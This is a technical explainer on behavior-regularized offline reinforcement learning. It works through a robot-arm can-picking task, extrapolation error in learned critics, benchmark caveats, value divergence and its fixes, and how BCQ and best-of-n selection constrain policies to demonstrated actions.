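# Behavior-regularized offline reinforcement learning: keeping learned policies close to demonstration data

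## Reinforcement learning and behavior cloning from a fixed dataset

Offline reinforcement learning trains a program to act using a fixed set of recorded experience, without letting it try actions during training. It suits settings where trial and error is slow, expensive or dangerous, such as robotics, medicine and recommendation systems. The records show what a person or machine did in each situation and what happened as a result. A program that only copies the recorded actions will usually do about as well as the person or machine that took them. A program that also learns from the outcomes may do better, but to do so it must estimate how well unrecorded actions would work, and those estimates are unreliable. Behavior-regularized methods limit the effect of these errors by keeping the learned behavior close to the recorded behavior.

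### A robot arm and its demonstrations

In the Can task, a simulated robot arm has to pick a soda can out of a large bin and put it in a smaller one. The task comes from robomimic, a public collection of demonstrations by people who steered the arm remotely (Mandlekar, Xu et al., *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, 2021).

At each time step, which lasts a twentieth of a second, the arm is in a state s. *DIA* (2026) lists 23 numbers for this state, which cover the pose of the gripper, the opening of its fingers and the pose of the can. An action a is 7 numbers that specify how to shift and turn the gripper and whether to open or close it. After each action, the simulator returns a next state s′ and a reward r, which here is 1 when the can lands in the right bin and 0 at every other step.

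The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by a discount γ once for every step into the future: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … With γ = 0.99, a success after 100 steps gives a return of about 0.37 and a success after 200 steps about 0.13, so quicker successes count for more. Some papers, including *Adaptive Q-Chunking for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) on this same task, instead use a reward of −1 for every unfinished step and 0 on success. If a failed episode is treated as running forever, this convention only shifts and rescales the returns.

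A policy π is the rule that picks actions, either one action π(s) per state or a probability π(a|s) for each possible action. Learning aims at the policy with the highest expected return. Three quantities describe how a policy is doing:

- V(s), the value, is the expected return from state s onward.
- Q(s,a), the Q-function, is the expected return after taking action a in s and following the policy from then on.
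- A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), the advantage, is how much better a is than the policy's average action in s.

Suppose the gripper hovers over the can. Lowering it further has a Q-value of 0.45, while closing the fingers now has 0.10, because they would tip the can over. A policy that lowers the gripper six times in seven has V = 0.40 here, so lowering has an advantage of 0.05 and closing early one of −0.30. (The numbers are invented.)

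### The actor-critic loop

Nobody hands the learner these Q-values. It estimates them with a neural network, the critic, and a second network, the actor, plays the part of the policy. The critic learns from the fact that the value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. For a recorded transition (s, a, r, s′) this gives the Bellman target

y = r + γQ(s′, π(s′)),

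or simply y = r if the episode truly ended there. Training then alternates between two steps.

1. The critic step computes y for a batch of transitions and adjusts Q to shrink the squared gap (y − Q(s,a))². The Q inside y is normally a slowly updated copy of the critic, so that the target does not jump with every update.
2. The actor step holds the critic still and adjusts π so that Q(s, π(s)) goes up. Since the critic is differentiable, its gradient gives the direction in which to nudge the seven action numbers.

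At first, only the last transition of a successful episode carries any reward. Its value moves toward 1, the step before it then gets a target near 0.99, the one before that near 0.98, and so on back to the start. The 300 demonstrations of Can by operators of mixed skill hold 62,756 transitions, or about 209 steps each, so the first step of a typical demonstration has a value near 0.12. Training on targets that contain the critic's own estimates, called bootstrapping, lets one reward at the end inform two hundred earlier decisions, but it also passes errors backward. Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Minari*, a library of offline datasets, warn that treating a time limit as a true ending biases the value estimates.

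In ordinary, online reinforcement learning, the arm would now run the new policy and add the results to its data. If the critic had overrated some movement, the arm would try it and drop the can, and the critic would then lower its estimate.

### The offline problem and the behavior policy

An offline learner must find a policy with a high return from a fixed dataset D of transitions, without being able to try the policy and correct its errors. In the Bellman update, s, a, r and s′ come from the data, but π(s′) comes from the actor and may be an action that no demonstrator took at s′. The critic's error on such actions is called extrapolation error, and most methods in this field are designed to limit it.

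Behavior-regularized methods keep the learned policy close to the behavior policy, written π_b. *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tucker and Nachum, 2019) defines π_b as the conditional distribution of actions given states in the dataset. This definition works however many people produced the data. If two operators steer left around an obstacle and four steer right, and each contributes equally many records there, then π_b assigns probability 1/3 to left and 2/3 to right, even if no single operator behaves that way.

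The mixture also overrepresents slow operators, because their demonstrations contain more records. In *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared robomimic's two most experienced operators with its two least experienced on Square, a task of fitting a nut over a rod. The less experienced pair's demonstrations lasted 1.93 times as long on average, so they supplied 66% of the training sequences in a set with equal numbers of demonstrations from each pair. A method that stays close to π_b therefore stays somewhat closer to the less experienced operators than it would if each demonstration counted equally.

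People also act on what they remember, such as a grasp that slipped a second ago, but a distribution that depends only on the current state averages over differences in memory. π_b itself is never available, only samples from it, so Wu and colleagues, like many others, fit a model to those samples and use this "cloned policy" in its place.

### Behavior cloning

Fitting such a model is behavior cloning (BC), the simplest way to learn from demonstrations. It treats each recorded state as an input and the recorded action as the correct answer, and it ignores the rewards, so it copies a fumbled grasp as faithfully as a clean one. Two losses are common:

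- Squared error: the average of ‖π(s) − a‖² over the dataset.
- Negative log-likelihood: the average of −log π(a|s), which is small when the policy gives high probability to what the demonstrators did.

For a Gaussian policy of fixed width, minimizing squared error is equivalent to maximizing likelihood. With more flexible distributions, the two can give different results when demonstrators disagree. If some demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, squared error is smallest at the average of their actions, a path roughly through the middle that none of them took. A likelihood loss with a flexible enough distribution, such as a mixture of several Gaussians, can keep left and right as separate options.

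Even a well-fitted clone can fail over a whole episode. If it makes an unrecoverable slip with probability 0.1% per step, it succeeds in about 81% of 209-step episodes, but at 1% per step it succeeds in only 12%. Clones usually fail by drifting. A slightly wrong movement leaves the gripper a few millimeters from where any demonstrator had it, so the clone has no example to follow and its next movement is worse. If the first error, with probability ε per step, spoils the rest of an episode of T steps, the expected number of spoiled steps is about εT²/2 for small ε. If errors were independent, as in labeling photographs, the expected number of errors would be only εT.

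Some imitation methods predict a block of actions at a time, so with blocks of ten, the chain of 209 decisions shrinks to 21. Adding a critic does not remove the difficulty. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) found that poor generalization to states the policy met only at test time often limited offline reinforcement learning too.

### Measuring distance from the demonstrators

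Keeping a policy close to π_b requires a measure of closeness. Four measures are common in the literature. A learned policy that always goes left at the obstacle, where the demonstrators went left a third of the time, shows how they differ.

**Squared error**, ‖π(s) − a‖², measures how far the policy's chosen movement is from the recorded one. Its average over the demonstrators' actions equals the squared distance to their mean action plus a constant, so using it as a constraint pulls the policy toward that mean, which causes the problem described above.

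**KL divergence from the policy to the data**,

KL(π‖π_b) = E_{a∼π}[log π(a|s) − log π_b(a|s)],

is the cost of doing what the demonstrators seldom did. For the always-left policy it is log 3, about 1.1. Had only one recorded action in a thousand gone left, it would be 6.9, however good the left route might be. Dropping the right-hand route costs nothing extra.

**KL divergence from the data to the policy**,

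KL(π_b‖π) = E_{a∼π_b}[log π_b(a|s) − log π(a|s)],

is the cost of failing to do what the demonstrators did. Here it is infinite, because the policy gives the right-hand route no probability at all. Apart from a term that does not depend on π, this is the negative log-likelihood of behavior cloning, so minimizing one minimizes the other.

**Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD)** compares two clouds of sampled actions. With x and x′ drawn from π, y and y′ from π_b, and a kernel k that is near 1 for similar actions and near 0 for dissimilar ones,

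MMD² = E[k(x,x′)] − 2E[k(x,y)] + E[k(y,y′)].

The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between two policies is small when actions from different policies are about as similar, on average, as actions from the same policy. A kernel k measures this similarity. Suppose k is 1 for two actions on the same side and 0 otherwise, and the demonstrations go left one third of the time and right two thirds. The squared MMD from the demonstrations is then 8/9 for a policy that always goes left and 2/9 for one that always goes right.

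MMD needs only samples, whereas computing either KL divergence directly requires probabilities. But the dataset usually contains only one action for each recorded state, which is too few samples for MMD. Wu and colleagues therefore use the cloned policy in place of π_b, both for MMD and for the direct estimate of KL(π‖π_b). If the clone is inaccurate, the constraint pulls the learned policy toward the wrong distribution.

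### D4RL, robomimic and OGBench

Researchers compare methods mostly on three public benchmarks. Each pairs datasets with a simulator in which to test the finished policy.

Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, a project from UC Berkeley and Google Brain, assembled data of very different origins. The locomotion sets record simulated walkers under policies trained to various levels by online reinforcement learning. In AntMaze, a planner guides a four-legged robot through mazes. Adroit, a simulated 24-joint hand, has 25 human demonstrations for each of its tasks, alongside larger sets from trained policies, and the Kitchen sets are human too. The normalized score is

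100 × (score − random score) / (expert score − random score),

and the "expert" varies by domain: a trained agent for locomotion, a cloned policy improved by reinforcement learning for Adroit, an estimate of the maximum possible score for AntMaze and Kitchen. Scores above 100 are thus quite possible on Adroit. Later work sometimes changes the reference. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, set 100 at the average return of each dataset, and such numbers do not belong in one column with D4RL's.

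Robomimic, from Stanford and the University of Texas at Austin, has five simulated tasks and three on a real arm. The human data for the simulated tasks consist of either 200 demonstrations by one skilled operator or 300 by six operators of varying skill, and two tasks also have machine-generated data. Mandlekar and colleagues report the success rate of the best checkpoint from each training run, which inflates the results for every method. Choosing the last checkpoint or the one with the lowest validation loss instead lowered success rates by 10% to 100% in relative terms. The time limit also affects success rates. With 100 demonstrations from two inexperienced operators on the Square task, Guo and colleagues measured 35% success within the standard 25 seconds and 52% within 100 seconds. With demonstrations from the experienced pair, the extra time added two percentage points.

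*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), from Berkeley and Princeton, is newer and contains no human data. It uses scripted and trained policies to control the quality of its datasets. It has 85 datasets in 8 types of environment, and many require the learner to join pieces of different recordings into a route that none of them contains. The original score is the average success rate over five goals per task. Work on ordinary offline reinforcement learning uses "single-task" versions, which fix one goal and add the matching reward to the data.

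*What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (2026) calls the standard D4RL tasks saturated as of 2024. That is fair for locomotion and nearly so for AntMaze, where *ReBRAC-v2* (Tarasov and Katzschmann, 2026) reports an average score of 90.2 for its behavior-regularized actor-critic. The Adroit tasks with human data are not saturated. On the versions that Younis and colleagues regenerated with current software, the best score among six algorithms was 13.9 for opening a door and 1.5 for relocating a ball, compared with more than 100 on expert data. The human datasets have only 25 demonstrations per task, so the low scores may be due as much to the data as to the algorithms.

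Imitation alone solves the easy robomimic tasks almost every time. *SegDiff* (2026) reports results for three methods trained on 200 demonstrations. All three solved Lift, the simplest task, in every trial, Can in 96 to 98% of trials, and Square in 88 to 94%. Square is still a useful test when the demonstrations come from mixed operators and the policy works from camera images. *SERNF* (2026) reports a 61% success rate for imitation in that setting.

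OGBench has not been solved. Tarasov and Katzschmann report an average score of 74.8 on the 50 tasks that most papers share and 40.6 on the other 185, with near-perfect scores on some tasks and very low scores on others. In their comparison, plain behavior cloning averages 2.8 on the shared tasks. OGBench leaves the most room for offline reinforcement learning, but because copying hardly works there and no human supplied the data, a high score is weak evidence of how well a method would learn from human demonstrations.

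Small differences on any of the three deserve some suspicion. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes D4RL as still the standard suite, but notes that differing protocols make direct comparison difficult. Omi and colleagues trained more than 160,000 policies on 114 datasets and found that careful tuning often changed the order of the algorithms. Behavior cloning, often near the bottom of published rankings, became much more competitive after tuning.

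## How learned value functions go wrong on actions missing from the data

Extrapolation error starts in the Bellman target, r + γQ(s′, π(s′)), when the actor selects an action at s′ that no demonstrator took. The critic's value for that action is extrapolated from other data, but training uses it as if it were a correct label.

In the earlier example of the gripper hovering over the can, every demonstrator either lowered it or closed the fingers, and the critic has learned a value of 0.45 for lowering, which is about right. For swinging the arm sideways at full speed, which nobody did, the network outputs 0.70. (These numbers are also invented.) The actor step raises Q(s, π(s)), so it shifts the policy toward the sideways swing. In the next critic step, the transition leading into this state gets a target of 0.99 × 0.70 ≈ 0.69 instead of 0.99 × 0.45 ≈ 0.45, so the critic now learns the wrong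 value for a careful approach to the can that was actually demonstrated. A round later, the error reaches the step before it. The dataset can't correct the 0.70 because it has no record of what a sideways swing does.

Critics often overestimate the value of actions missing from the data. Most critics are ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear and tend to continue the trend at the edge of the data beyond it. The maximization then selects actions where that trend raises the estimate and ignores those where it lowers it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how, in Q-learning, the maximum over all actions in the target selects optimistic errors, which bootstrapping then spreads to other estimates.

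*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) trained critics using only recorded actions in the targets, then searched for the action with the highest estimated value in each state. In a dataset from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that hops forward, the recorded actions averaged 62% of the maximum possible length, and the highest-valued actions averaged 95%. In a dataset for twirling a pen with the Adroit hand, the figures were 84% and 99%. An actor that maximizes such a critic's estimates therefore chooses actions near the motors' limits, regardless of what the demonstrators did.

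### Absent data, model bias and training mismatch

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, gave extrapolation error its name and attributed it to three related causes.

**Absent data** is the case of the sideways swing. Without enough records near (s′, π(s′)), the estimate there can be arbitrarily bad.

**Model bias** arises when outcomes are partly random. Suppose a hasty grasp holds the can half the time, but the dataset contains it only once, successfully. The critic will then value the grasp as if it always worked. Fujimoto and colleagues analyzed a critic that stores a separate number for every state and action. They showed that Q-learning on a fixed dataset converges to the optimal values of a different environment, in which each outcome occurs as often as it does in the data and an untried action ends the episode with a payoff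 equal to its initial table entry. If the table started at 1, every untried action in Can would keep that value, the same as the value of dropping the can in the right bin.

**Training mismatch** can occur even with plenty of data. The critic's loss is an average over the dataset, so common actions dominate it. If 990 of 1,000 records near some state show lowering and 10 show closing the fingers, training a network of limited capacity will slightly reduce the error on lowering even if that leaves a large error on closing. A policy that closes the fingers then depends on the critic where it fits worst. Giving the policy's actions more weight in the loss helps only if the dataset contains them.

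More demonstrations from the same operators reduce model bias but add little of the missing data, because the operators will still avoid sideways swings. In a task without randomness, a single record shows what an action does. For such tasks, Fujimoto and colleagues proved that a tabular value estimate is free of extrapolation error under every reward function if and only if the policy stays within the recorded state-action pairs. Their algorithm, BCQ, approximates this rule by choosing among actions that are likely under a model of the data.

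### How a small bias accumulates

Errors need not lean upward to cause overestimation. Suppose every state offers ten actions, all worth exactly 0, and the critic's estimates have independent normal errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The largest of the ten estimates still averages about 1.54, and the largest is the one that enters the target. If fresh errors of the same size arise at every backup, the bias b settles where

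b = γ(b + 1.54), which gives b = 1.54γ/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.99, this limit is about 152. Starting from zero, the bias is about 15 after ten rounds of backups and 97 after a hundred. With two well-sampled actions and errors of standard deviation 0.1, the expected maximum is 0.056 and the limit is about 5.6. The smaller errors lower the limit by a factor of 10, and having fewer candidates lowers it by a factor of 2.7. A constraint that keeps the policy near the data can help in both ways, because it removes candidates that tend to have the largest errors.

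The calculation assumes that errors are independent across actions and rounds, that they are equally large everywhere, and that episodes never end. In a real critic, similar actions have similar errors, which lowers the maximum, but an actor that follows the critic's gradient through a continuous range of movements has far more than ten candidates. With episodes of 209 steps, the average length of the mixed-operator Can demonstrations, the bias at the first step would still be about 134. No return in Can exceeds 1, so errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 would be enough to lift the first-step estimate above any possible return.

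### The Hopper experiments

Fujimoto and colleagues tested an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), on Hopper. In each experiment, a "behavioral" DDPG agent produced the data, and another DDPG agent with its own random starting weights learned from those data without ever acting during training. The datasets differed in how much they covered:

- **Final buffer.** The behavioral agent trained for a million steps with strong random noise (scale 0.5) added to its actions. The offline agent then learned from all million transitions, which included both clumsy and competent hopping.
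- **Concurrent.** Both agents trained side by side for a million steps on the same growing set of transitions. Only the behavioral agent chose actions, with milder noise (scale 0.1).
- **Imitation.** A fully trained agent served as the expert and recorded a million transitions. The experts were the best five of 15 training runs.

The researchers ran each experiment with five random seeds and tested the agents every 5,000 steps. They checked the critic by running the current policy from 100 recorded state-action pairs and comparing the actual returns with the critic's estimates.

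The offline agent did much worse than the behavioral agent on all three datasets. The final buffer had broad coverage, but the offline agent's value estimates were still highly unstable. In the concurrent experiment, the offline agent did worse in every trial, although both agents used the same algorithm and the same data. The behavioral agent's estimates stayed stable while the offline agent's diverged. On the expert data, the offline agent soon moved to actions the expert did not take, its estimates diverged rapidly, and it failed to learn. Behavior cloning did better on that dataset than any other method in the comparison, so the data were good enough to learn from.

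Expert data causes this trouble because an expert policy takes nearly the same action each time it reaches a given state, so almost every alternative is missing from the data. Demonstrations by one skilled person have much the same weakness.

DDPG did learn offline from just 5,000 steps of random actions on two toy tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-joint arm, which are small enough for random behavior to cover. The problem also occurs with discrete actions. In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019) trained several algorithms on Atari games, where an action is one of a few joystick commands, using 10 million transitions per game from a single partly trained agent. Many of the algorithms performed worse than that agent.

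Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019), in *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite on 60 Atari games, where their offline learners outperformed the fully trained agent that had supplied the data. This was probably because they learned from everything the agent had experienced during training, from its first random moves onward, which included the consequences of many bad actions. Human demonstration sets rarely include a comparable range of bad actions.

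### Why acting corrects the critic

If the arm overestimates the sideways swing while learning online, it soon tries the swing, misses the can, and corrects the estimate. Underestimates take longer to correct, because the learner tries those actions only by chance or through deliberate exploration. In offline training, the arm never tries the swing, so the swing's estimated value stays at 0.70 however long training lasts.

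Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of this correction is necessary. They repeated the concurrent experiment on 57 Atari games with Double DQN, which picks the highest-valued action directly and has no separate actor. Again the passive agent generally failed to learn from data that were sufficient for the active agent. The gap narrowed substantially when 10 to 20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own experience, and closed when half did.

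Their other experiments suggest that errors spreading through the bootstrapped targets are only part of the problem. In one, the passive agent trained on the active agent's targets instead of its own. The overestimation disappeared, but the passive agent still failed in all but the easiest games. In another, they copied a trained agent, including its weights, and continued training the copy on data from the frozen original. The copy started out as good as the original and then deteriorated. It also deteriorated when they trained it only to predict the returns that recorded actions had earned, with no bootstrapping or maximization in the targets. The copy predicted those returns well, but its estimates for rare actions drifted, and choosing the action with the highest estimate during play was enough for the drift to hurt performance.

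A two-state example from Fujimoto and colleagues shows the same problem without a neural network. In state 0, action A gives a reward of 1 and leads to state 1, where action B gives no reward and leads back to state 0. The dataset contains only these two transitions, which are optimal. An estimator that averages over each action's recorded uses has one example of each action, so at γ = 0.99 it values A at about 50.3 and B at about 49.7 in both states. These values are correct for the recorded state-action pairs, but the resulting policy also chooses A in state 1, where A gives no reward.

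Bootstrapping therefore amplifies extrapolation error, but the error can do harm without bootstrapping. If a method only stabilizes the critic's training, the policy can still select a badly estimated action afterward.

### When the estimates diverge

In the ten-action example, the bias stops growing at 152. The Hopper estimates did not settle in this way, and Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, offer an explanation that they call self-excitation. A network's outputs share parameters, so raising Q for one input also changes it for others. Write x for a recorded pair (s, a), x* for the next pair (s′, π(s′)), and k(x*, x) for how strongly an update at x moves the output at x*. (Formally, k is the inner product of the network's gradients at the two inputs, known as the neural tangent kernel.) An update that raises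 Q(x) in proportion to k(x, x) also raises its target in proportion to γk(x*, x). If

γk(x*, x) > k(x, x),

the target moves away faster than the estimate approaches it, and each update widens the gap. For a whole dataset, the same comparison yields a matrix, and training diverges if that matrix has an eigenvalue with a positive real part. In one run, Yue and colleagues used steps 450 to 500 to predict a collapse at step 605, and the network did collapse there. Their analysis assumes that the policy and k have settled, and it leaves out the slowly updated copy of the critic that most implementations use for targets.

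*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a small example in which value estimates diverge even though no action is missing from the data. There is one action and every reward is 0, so every true value is 0. State 1 leads to state 2, which leads back to itself. The critic has a single parameter θ and estimates the value as θ in state 1 and 2θ in state 2. With γ = 0.99, the target is 1.98θ in both states, so records from state 1 move θ away from zero and records from state 2 move it weakly back. If 99% of the records come from state 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, θ grows by about 9.7% per step, or roughly ten-thousandfold in 100 steps. With only one action, there is nothing to maximize over. The growth comes entirely from a mismatch in training, because the process spends nearly all its time in state 2 but only 1% of the records come from there.

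Value estimates can diverge even when the policy stays close to the data. Zhang, Kuppannagari and Prasanna (2021), in *BRAC+*, point out that a small KL divergence between the learned policy and the behavior policy still allows an arbitrarily large difference between their Q-values. They prove that, under certain assumptions about how the critic generalizes, the estimated value of the current policy rises with every iteration. The estimates could still level off, so the theorem shows a risk of divergence, not a certainty. To counter this risk, they penalize steep gradients in the critic.

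The network's design also affects stability. *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that in experiments with several cooperating agents and expert demonstrations, separate critics remained stable, while the estimates of a critic that combined the agents' values through a nonlinear network grew exponentially.

### Fixes inside the network

The most common fix is layer normalization, which rescales the outputs of each hidden layer to a standard mean and spread, so an extreme action can no longer produce ever larger signals inside the critic. *Active Advantage-Aligned Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) explains that this keeps Q-values within a bound set by the size of the network's weights, even for actions outside the dataset. Yue and colleagues found that it also weakens the link between recorded actions and distant ones, which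 drives self-excitation. Dropout and weight decay, two other standard regularizers, did not prevent divergence in their test.

Their results show that a method with a more stable critic can use a weaker constraint. On a large AntMaze dataset, they varied the weight of the imitation term in Diff-QL, which uses a diffusion model as its policy. A larger weight tightens the constraint. At a weight of 10, the policy never got out of the maze. At 0.5, it did fairly well until the critic diverged and the score fell to zero. With layer normalization, training at 0.5 remained stable. Across six AntMaze datasets, the normalized version averaged 80.8, compared with 29.6 for the original.

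Layer normalization helps most when data are scarce. Yue and colleagues kept a random 1% of the transitions in nine locomotion datasets and used them to train TD3+BC, an actor-critic method that adds a squared-error penalty when the actor's actions differ from the recorded ones. Layer normalization raised the total score over the nine tasks from 70 to 228. It made little difference on the full datasets.

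Changing the optimizer can have an equally large effect. Qiao, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *AdamO*, derived a stability condition for critics trained with Adam, the usual optimizer, and modified Adam to keep the critic's weight matrices closer to orthogonal. On the 25 human demonstrations of pen twirling, TD3+BC's critic diverged despite the imitation penalty, and the method scored −4.1. With the new optimizer for the critic alone, it scored 83.1. So a failure that seems to come from too weak a constraint may instead come from optimization. A stable critic was evidently not enough on the human data for opening a door, hammering a nail and relocating a ball, where TD3+BC still scored 0.5 or below with the same change.

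Even when a critic's values are bounded, they can rank actions in the wrong order. When *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* added layer normalization to its critics, the highest-valued Hopper actions still had 94% of the maximum length, compared with 95% before. Its proposed method, PARS, therefore also enlarges the rewards, which makes the normalized network distinguish more sharply between recorded and distant actions. It also trains the critic to give very low values to physically impossible actions far outside the permitted range. PARS still has a behavior constraint because it builds on TD3+BC, which includes one.

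These fixes make looser constraints workable, but they cannot supply the outcomes of actions missing from the data. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the critic's achievable loss can rise as the policy moves away from the behavior policy, because more of the targets then depend on unfamiliar actions. *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports strong performance from a plain Q-learning critic with no special protection against overestimation. But in that method, a cloned policy proposes the actions and the critic only ranks them, so the constraint applies to the choice of candidate actions instead of the critic's training.

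## Choosing only among actions that the data make likely

A critic can be unreliable on actions nobody took, so batch-constrained methods limit which actions it scores. They take candidate actions from the data, or from a model of the data, and use the critic to choose only among these. Fujimoto and colleagues proposed the idea in the 2019 paper that named extrapolation error, first as a rule for small tabular problems and then as a deep learning algorithm, BCQ (batch-constrained deep Q-learning).

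### The tabular rule and its guarantee

Ordinary Q-learning on a table of values builds its target from the highest value of any action at the next state. Batch-constrained Q-learning considers only the actions that the dataset D contains there:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α)Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′)], with the maximum over those a′ for which (s′,a′) is in D.

Here α is the learning rate. The finished policy also chooses only among actions that the data make likely. No target uses the critic's mistaken value of 0.70 for the sideways swing, because no demonstrator made that swing.

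The rule needs at least one recorded action at s′. Fujimoto and colleagues call a dataset coherent if every next state in it either ends the episode or starts another recorded transition. Complete episodes meet this condition, but an episode cut short by a time limit fails it at the last state, where no action was recorded.

Their main theorem concerns deterministic environments. Given a coherent dataset and the usual conditions on sampling and learning rate, the learned values converge to those of the best policy that uses only recorded transitions. Starting from any state in the data, this policy does at least as well as the behavior policy. In a deterministic environment, an action taken in a given state always has the same outcome, so one record of it is enough. The recorded transitions therefore match part of the environment exactly, and Q-learning finds the best policy within that part.

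The policy can also beat every demonstrator by joining pieces of different episodes. Suppose one operator takes 80 steps to lift the can and 120 to place it, while another takes 120 and 60, and both pass through the same state when the can leaves the bin. Their returns at γ = 0.99 are about 0.13 and 0.16. A policy that combines the first operator's lift with the second's placement takes 140 steps and gets a return of about 0.24.

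States in the real Can task are continuous, so two demonstrations will almost never contain exactly the same state. Without shared states, the tabular method could not combine parts of different demonstrations and would replay the one it started in. Any improvement depends on a network that produces similar outputs for similar states, and the theorem does not cover networks.

The guarantee also fails when outcomes are random. Fujimoto and colleagues show that the value estimates are exact under every reward function only if, for every state and action the policy uses, the data contain each outcome in its true proportion, which may take infinitely many records. Otherwise, the error at each step equals the mismatch in proportions, weighted by the value of the outcomes, plus the discounted error at later steps.

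The lucky-grasp problem therefore remains, and taking the maximum makes it worse. If operators tried ten different grasps once each in some state, and each grasp holds the can half the time, about five will be recorded as successes. The method picks one of those five and overrates it. If the grasp then fails, the can may roll to a spot that appears in no record, where the rule permits no action.

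### How deep BCQ proposes and selects actions

With continuous actions, a recorded action is a single point among infinitely many, so membership in D is too strict a test. BCQ replaces it with a generative model that produces actions resembling the recorded ones. In each state, the algorithm does three things:

1. A conditional variational autoencoder proposes n actions.
2. A perturbation network shifts each number in each proposal by at most Φ.
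3. The critic scores the shifted proposals, and the policy takes the best.

The autoencoder has two networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes a state and a recorded action and outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution over a short code z. The decoder rebuilds the action from the state and a sample of z. The training loss adds the squared error of the rebuilt action to a KL penalty that keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution. After training, the decoder generates new actions from the state and random codes. BCQ limits each entry of these codes to between −0.5 and 0.5, which favors typical actions over unusual ones.

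Ten proposals cover a seven-dimensional action space very thinly. The perturbation network compensates by moving each proposal a short way along the critic's gradient, so the policy can make small improvements without drawing thousands of samples.

BCQ trains two critics, Q₁ and Q₂, toward a shared target:

y = r + γ maxᵢ [λ min(Q₁(s′,aᵢ), Q₂(s′,aᵢ)) + (1 − λ) max(Q₁(s′,aᵢ), Q₂(s′,aᵢ))],

where the aᵢ are the shifted proposals at s′ and the Q values come from slowly updated copies. Fujimoto and colleagues used n = 10 and λ = 0.75. At that λ, each candidate receives the average of the two estimates minus a quarter of the gap between them. If the critics give one candidate 0.70 and 0.20 and another 0.42 and 0.40, the first has the higher average, but its combined value is 0.325 against 0.405, so the second one sets the target. Critics tend to disagree where data are thin, so the mixture steers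 the policy away from such places.

Minimizing disagreement between critics is not enough by itself to keep a policy close to the data. In a separate test on expert Hopper data, Fujimoto and colleagues trained policies to minimize the spread of value estimates across 4 or 10 critics, with no generative model. The estimates stayed stable, but the policies still strayed from the expert's actions and performed worse than BCQ.

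With n = 1 and Φ = 0, there is only one candidate action, so BCQ is behavior cloning with an autoencoder. Raising n or Φ loosens the constraint. As n approaches infinity and Φ approaches the full range of the action space, BCQ approaches ordinary Q-learning and takes on all its problems.

### What the number of candidates controls

The effect of n is easiest to see with the perturbation switched off (Φ = 0). Write μ(a|s) for the proposal model, which is a clone of π_b, and π_n for the policy that takes the best of n proposals. For a to win, one of the n draws must be a and the other n − 1 must score lower. If F(a) is the chance that a fresh proposal scores lower than a, and ties never happen, then

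π_n(a|s) = n μ(a|s) F(a)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ n μ(a|s).

So selection can make an action at most n times as likely as it was under the clone. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact probabilities for a finite set of outcomes, which imply the same bound. The paper studies language models that pick the best of several responses, but the arithmetic is identical.

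An unlimited n would give a support constraint, which allows any action the clone might propose, however rarely. A finite n also gives a density constraint, because it limits how much more often the policy can take each action than the clone does.

The bound carries over to the critic's mistakes. Let e(s,a) be the amount by which the critic overrates an action, or zero if it does not. Since no action becomes more than n times as likely,

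E_{a∼π_n}[e(s,a)] ≤ n E_{a∼μ}[e(s,a)].

If the critic overrates one action by 1, rates everything else correctly, and the clone proposes that action once in a thousand draws, the clone's expected error is 0.001. If the action always wins when proposed, the expected error for the best of n = 10 draws is 0.00996, almost the maximum tenfold increase. With a thousand candidates, it would be 0.63. Selection increases the error less when errors are spread evenly across actions. In the earlier example of equally good actions with standard normal errors, the expected overestimate is 0.40 for a single draw and 1.54 for the best of ten, well under the limit of 4.0.

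A small n can, however, make the policy miss good actions. If the one-in-a-thousand action is the best available, a policy that samples ten candidates finds it on only about 1% of its visits to that state. It would need about 693 candidates to have an even chance of finding it.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, put both effects into one bound. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the scores on the model's own proposals, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Up to constants, the policy falls short of a good comparison policy by at most

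C log(1/ε)/n + √n·ε,

provided n is large enough relative to C. C measures coverage: it is the ratio of the comparison policy's probability to the proposal model's, averaged over the comparison policy's actions. The first term is the risk that no good candidate turns up, and the second is the risk of picking an overrated one. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss really does grow in proportion to √n, and others in which even the best n leaves a loss of order ε^(2/3), when a better method could achieve order ε. For ε = 0.01 and ignoring constants, that is 0.046 instead of 0.01.

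They attribute the shortfall to n setting both how widely the method searches and how heavily it relies on the scores. Their alternative controls that reliance with a second parameter, so drawing more samples does not loosen the constraint. The analysis covers a single choice with a fixed scoring function. In BCQ, the critic learns from targets that depend on its own selections, so ε can itself rise with n.

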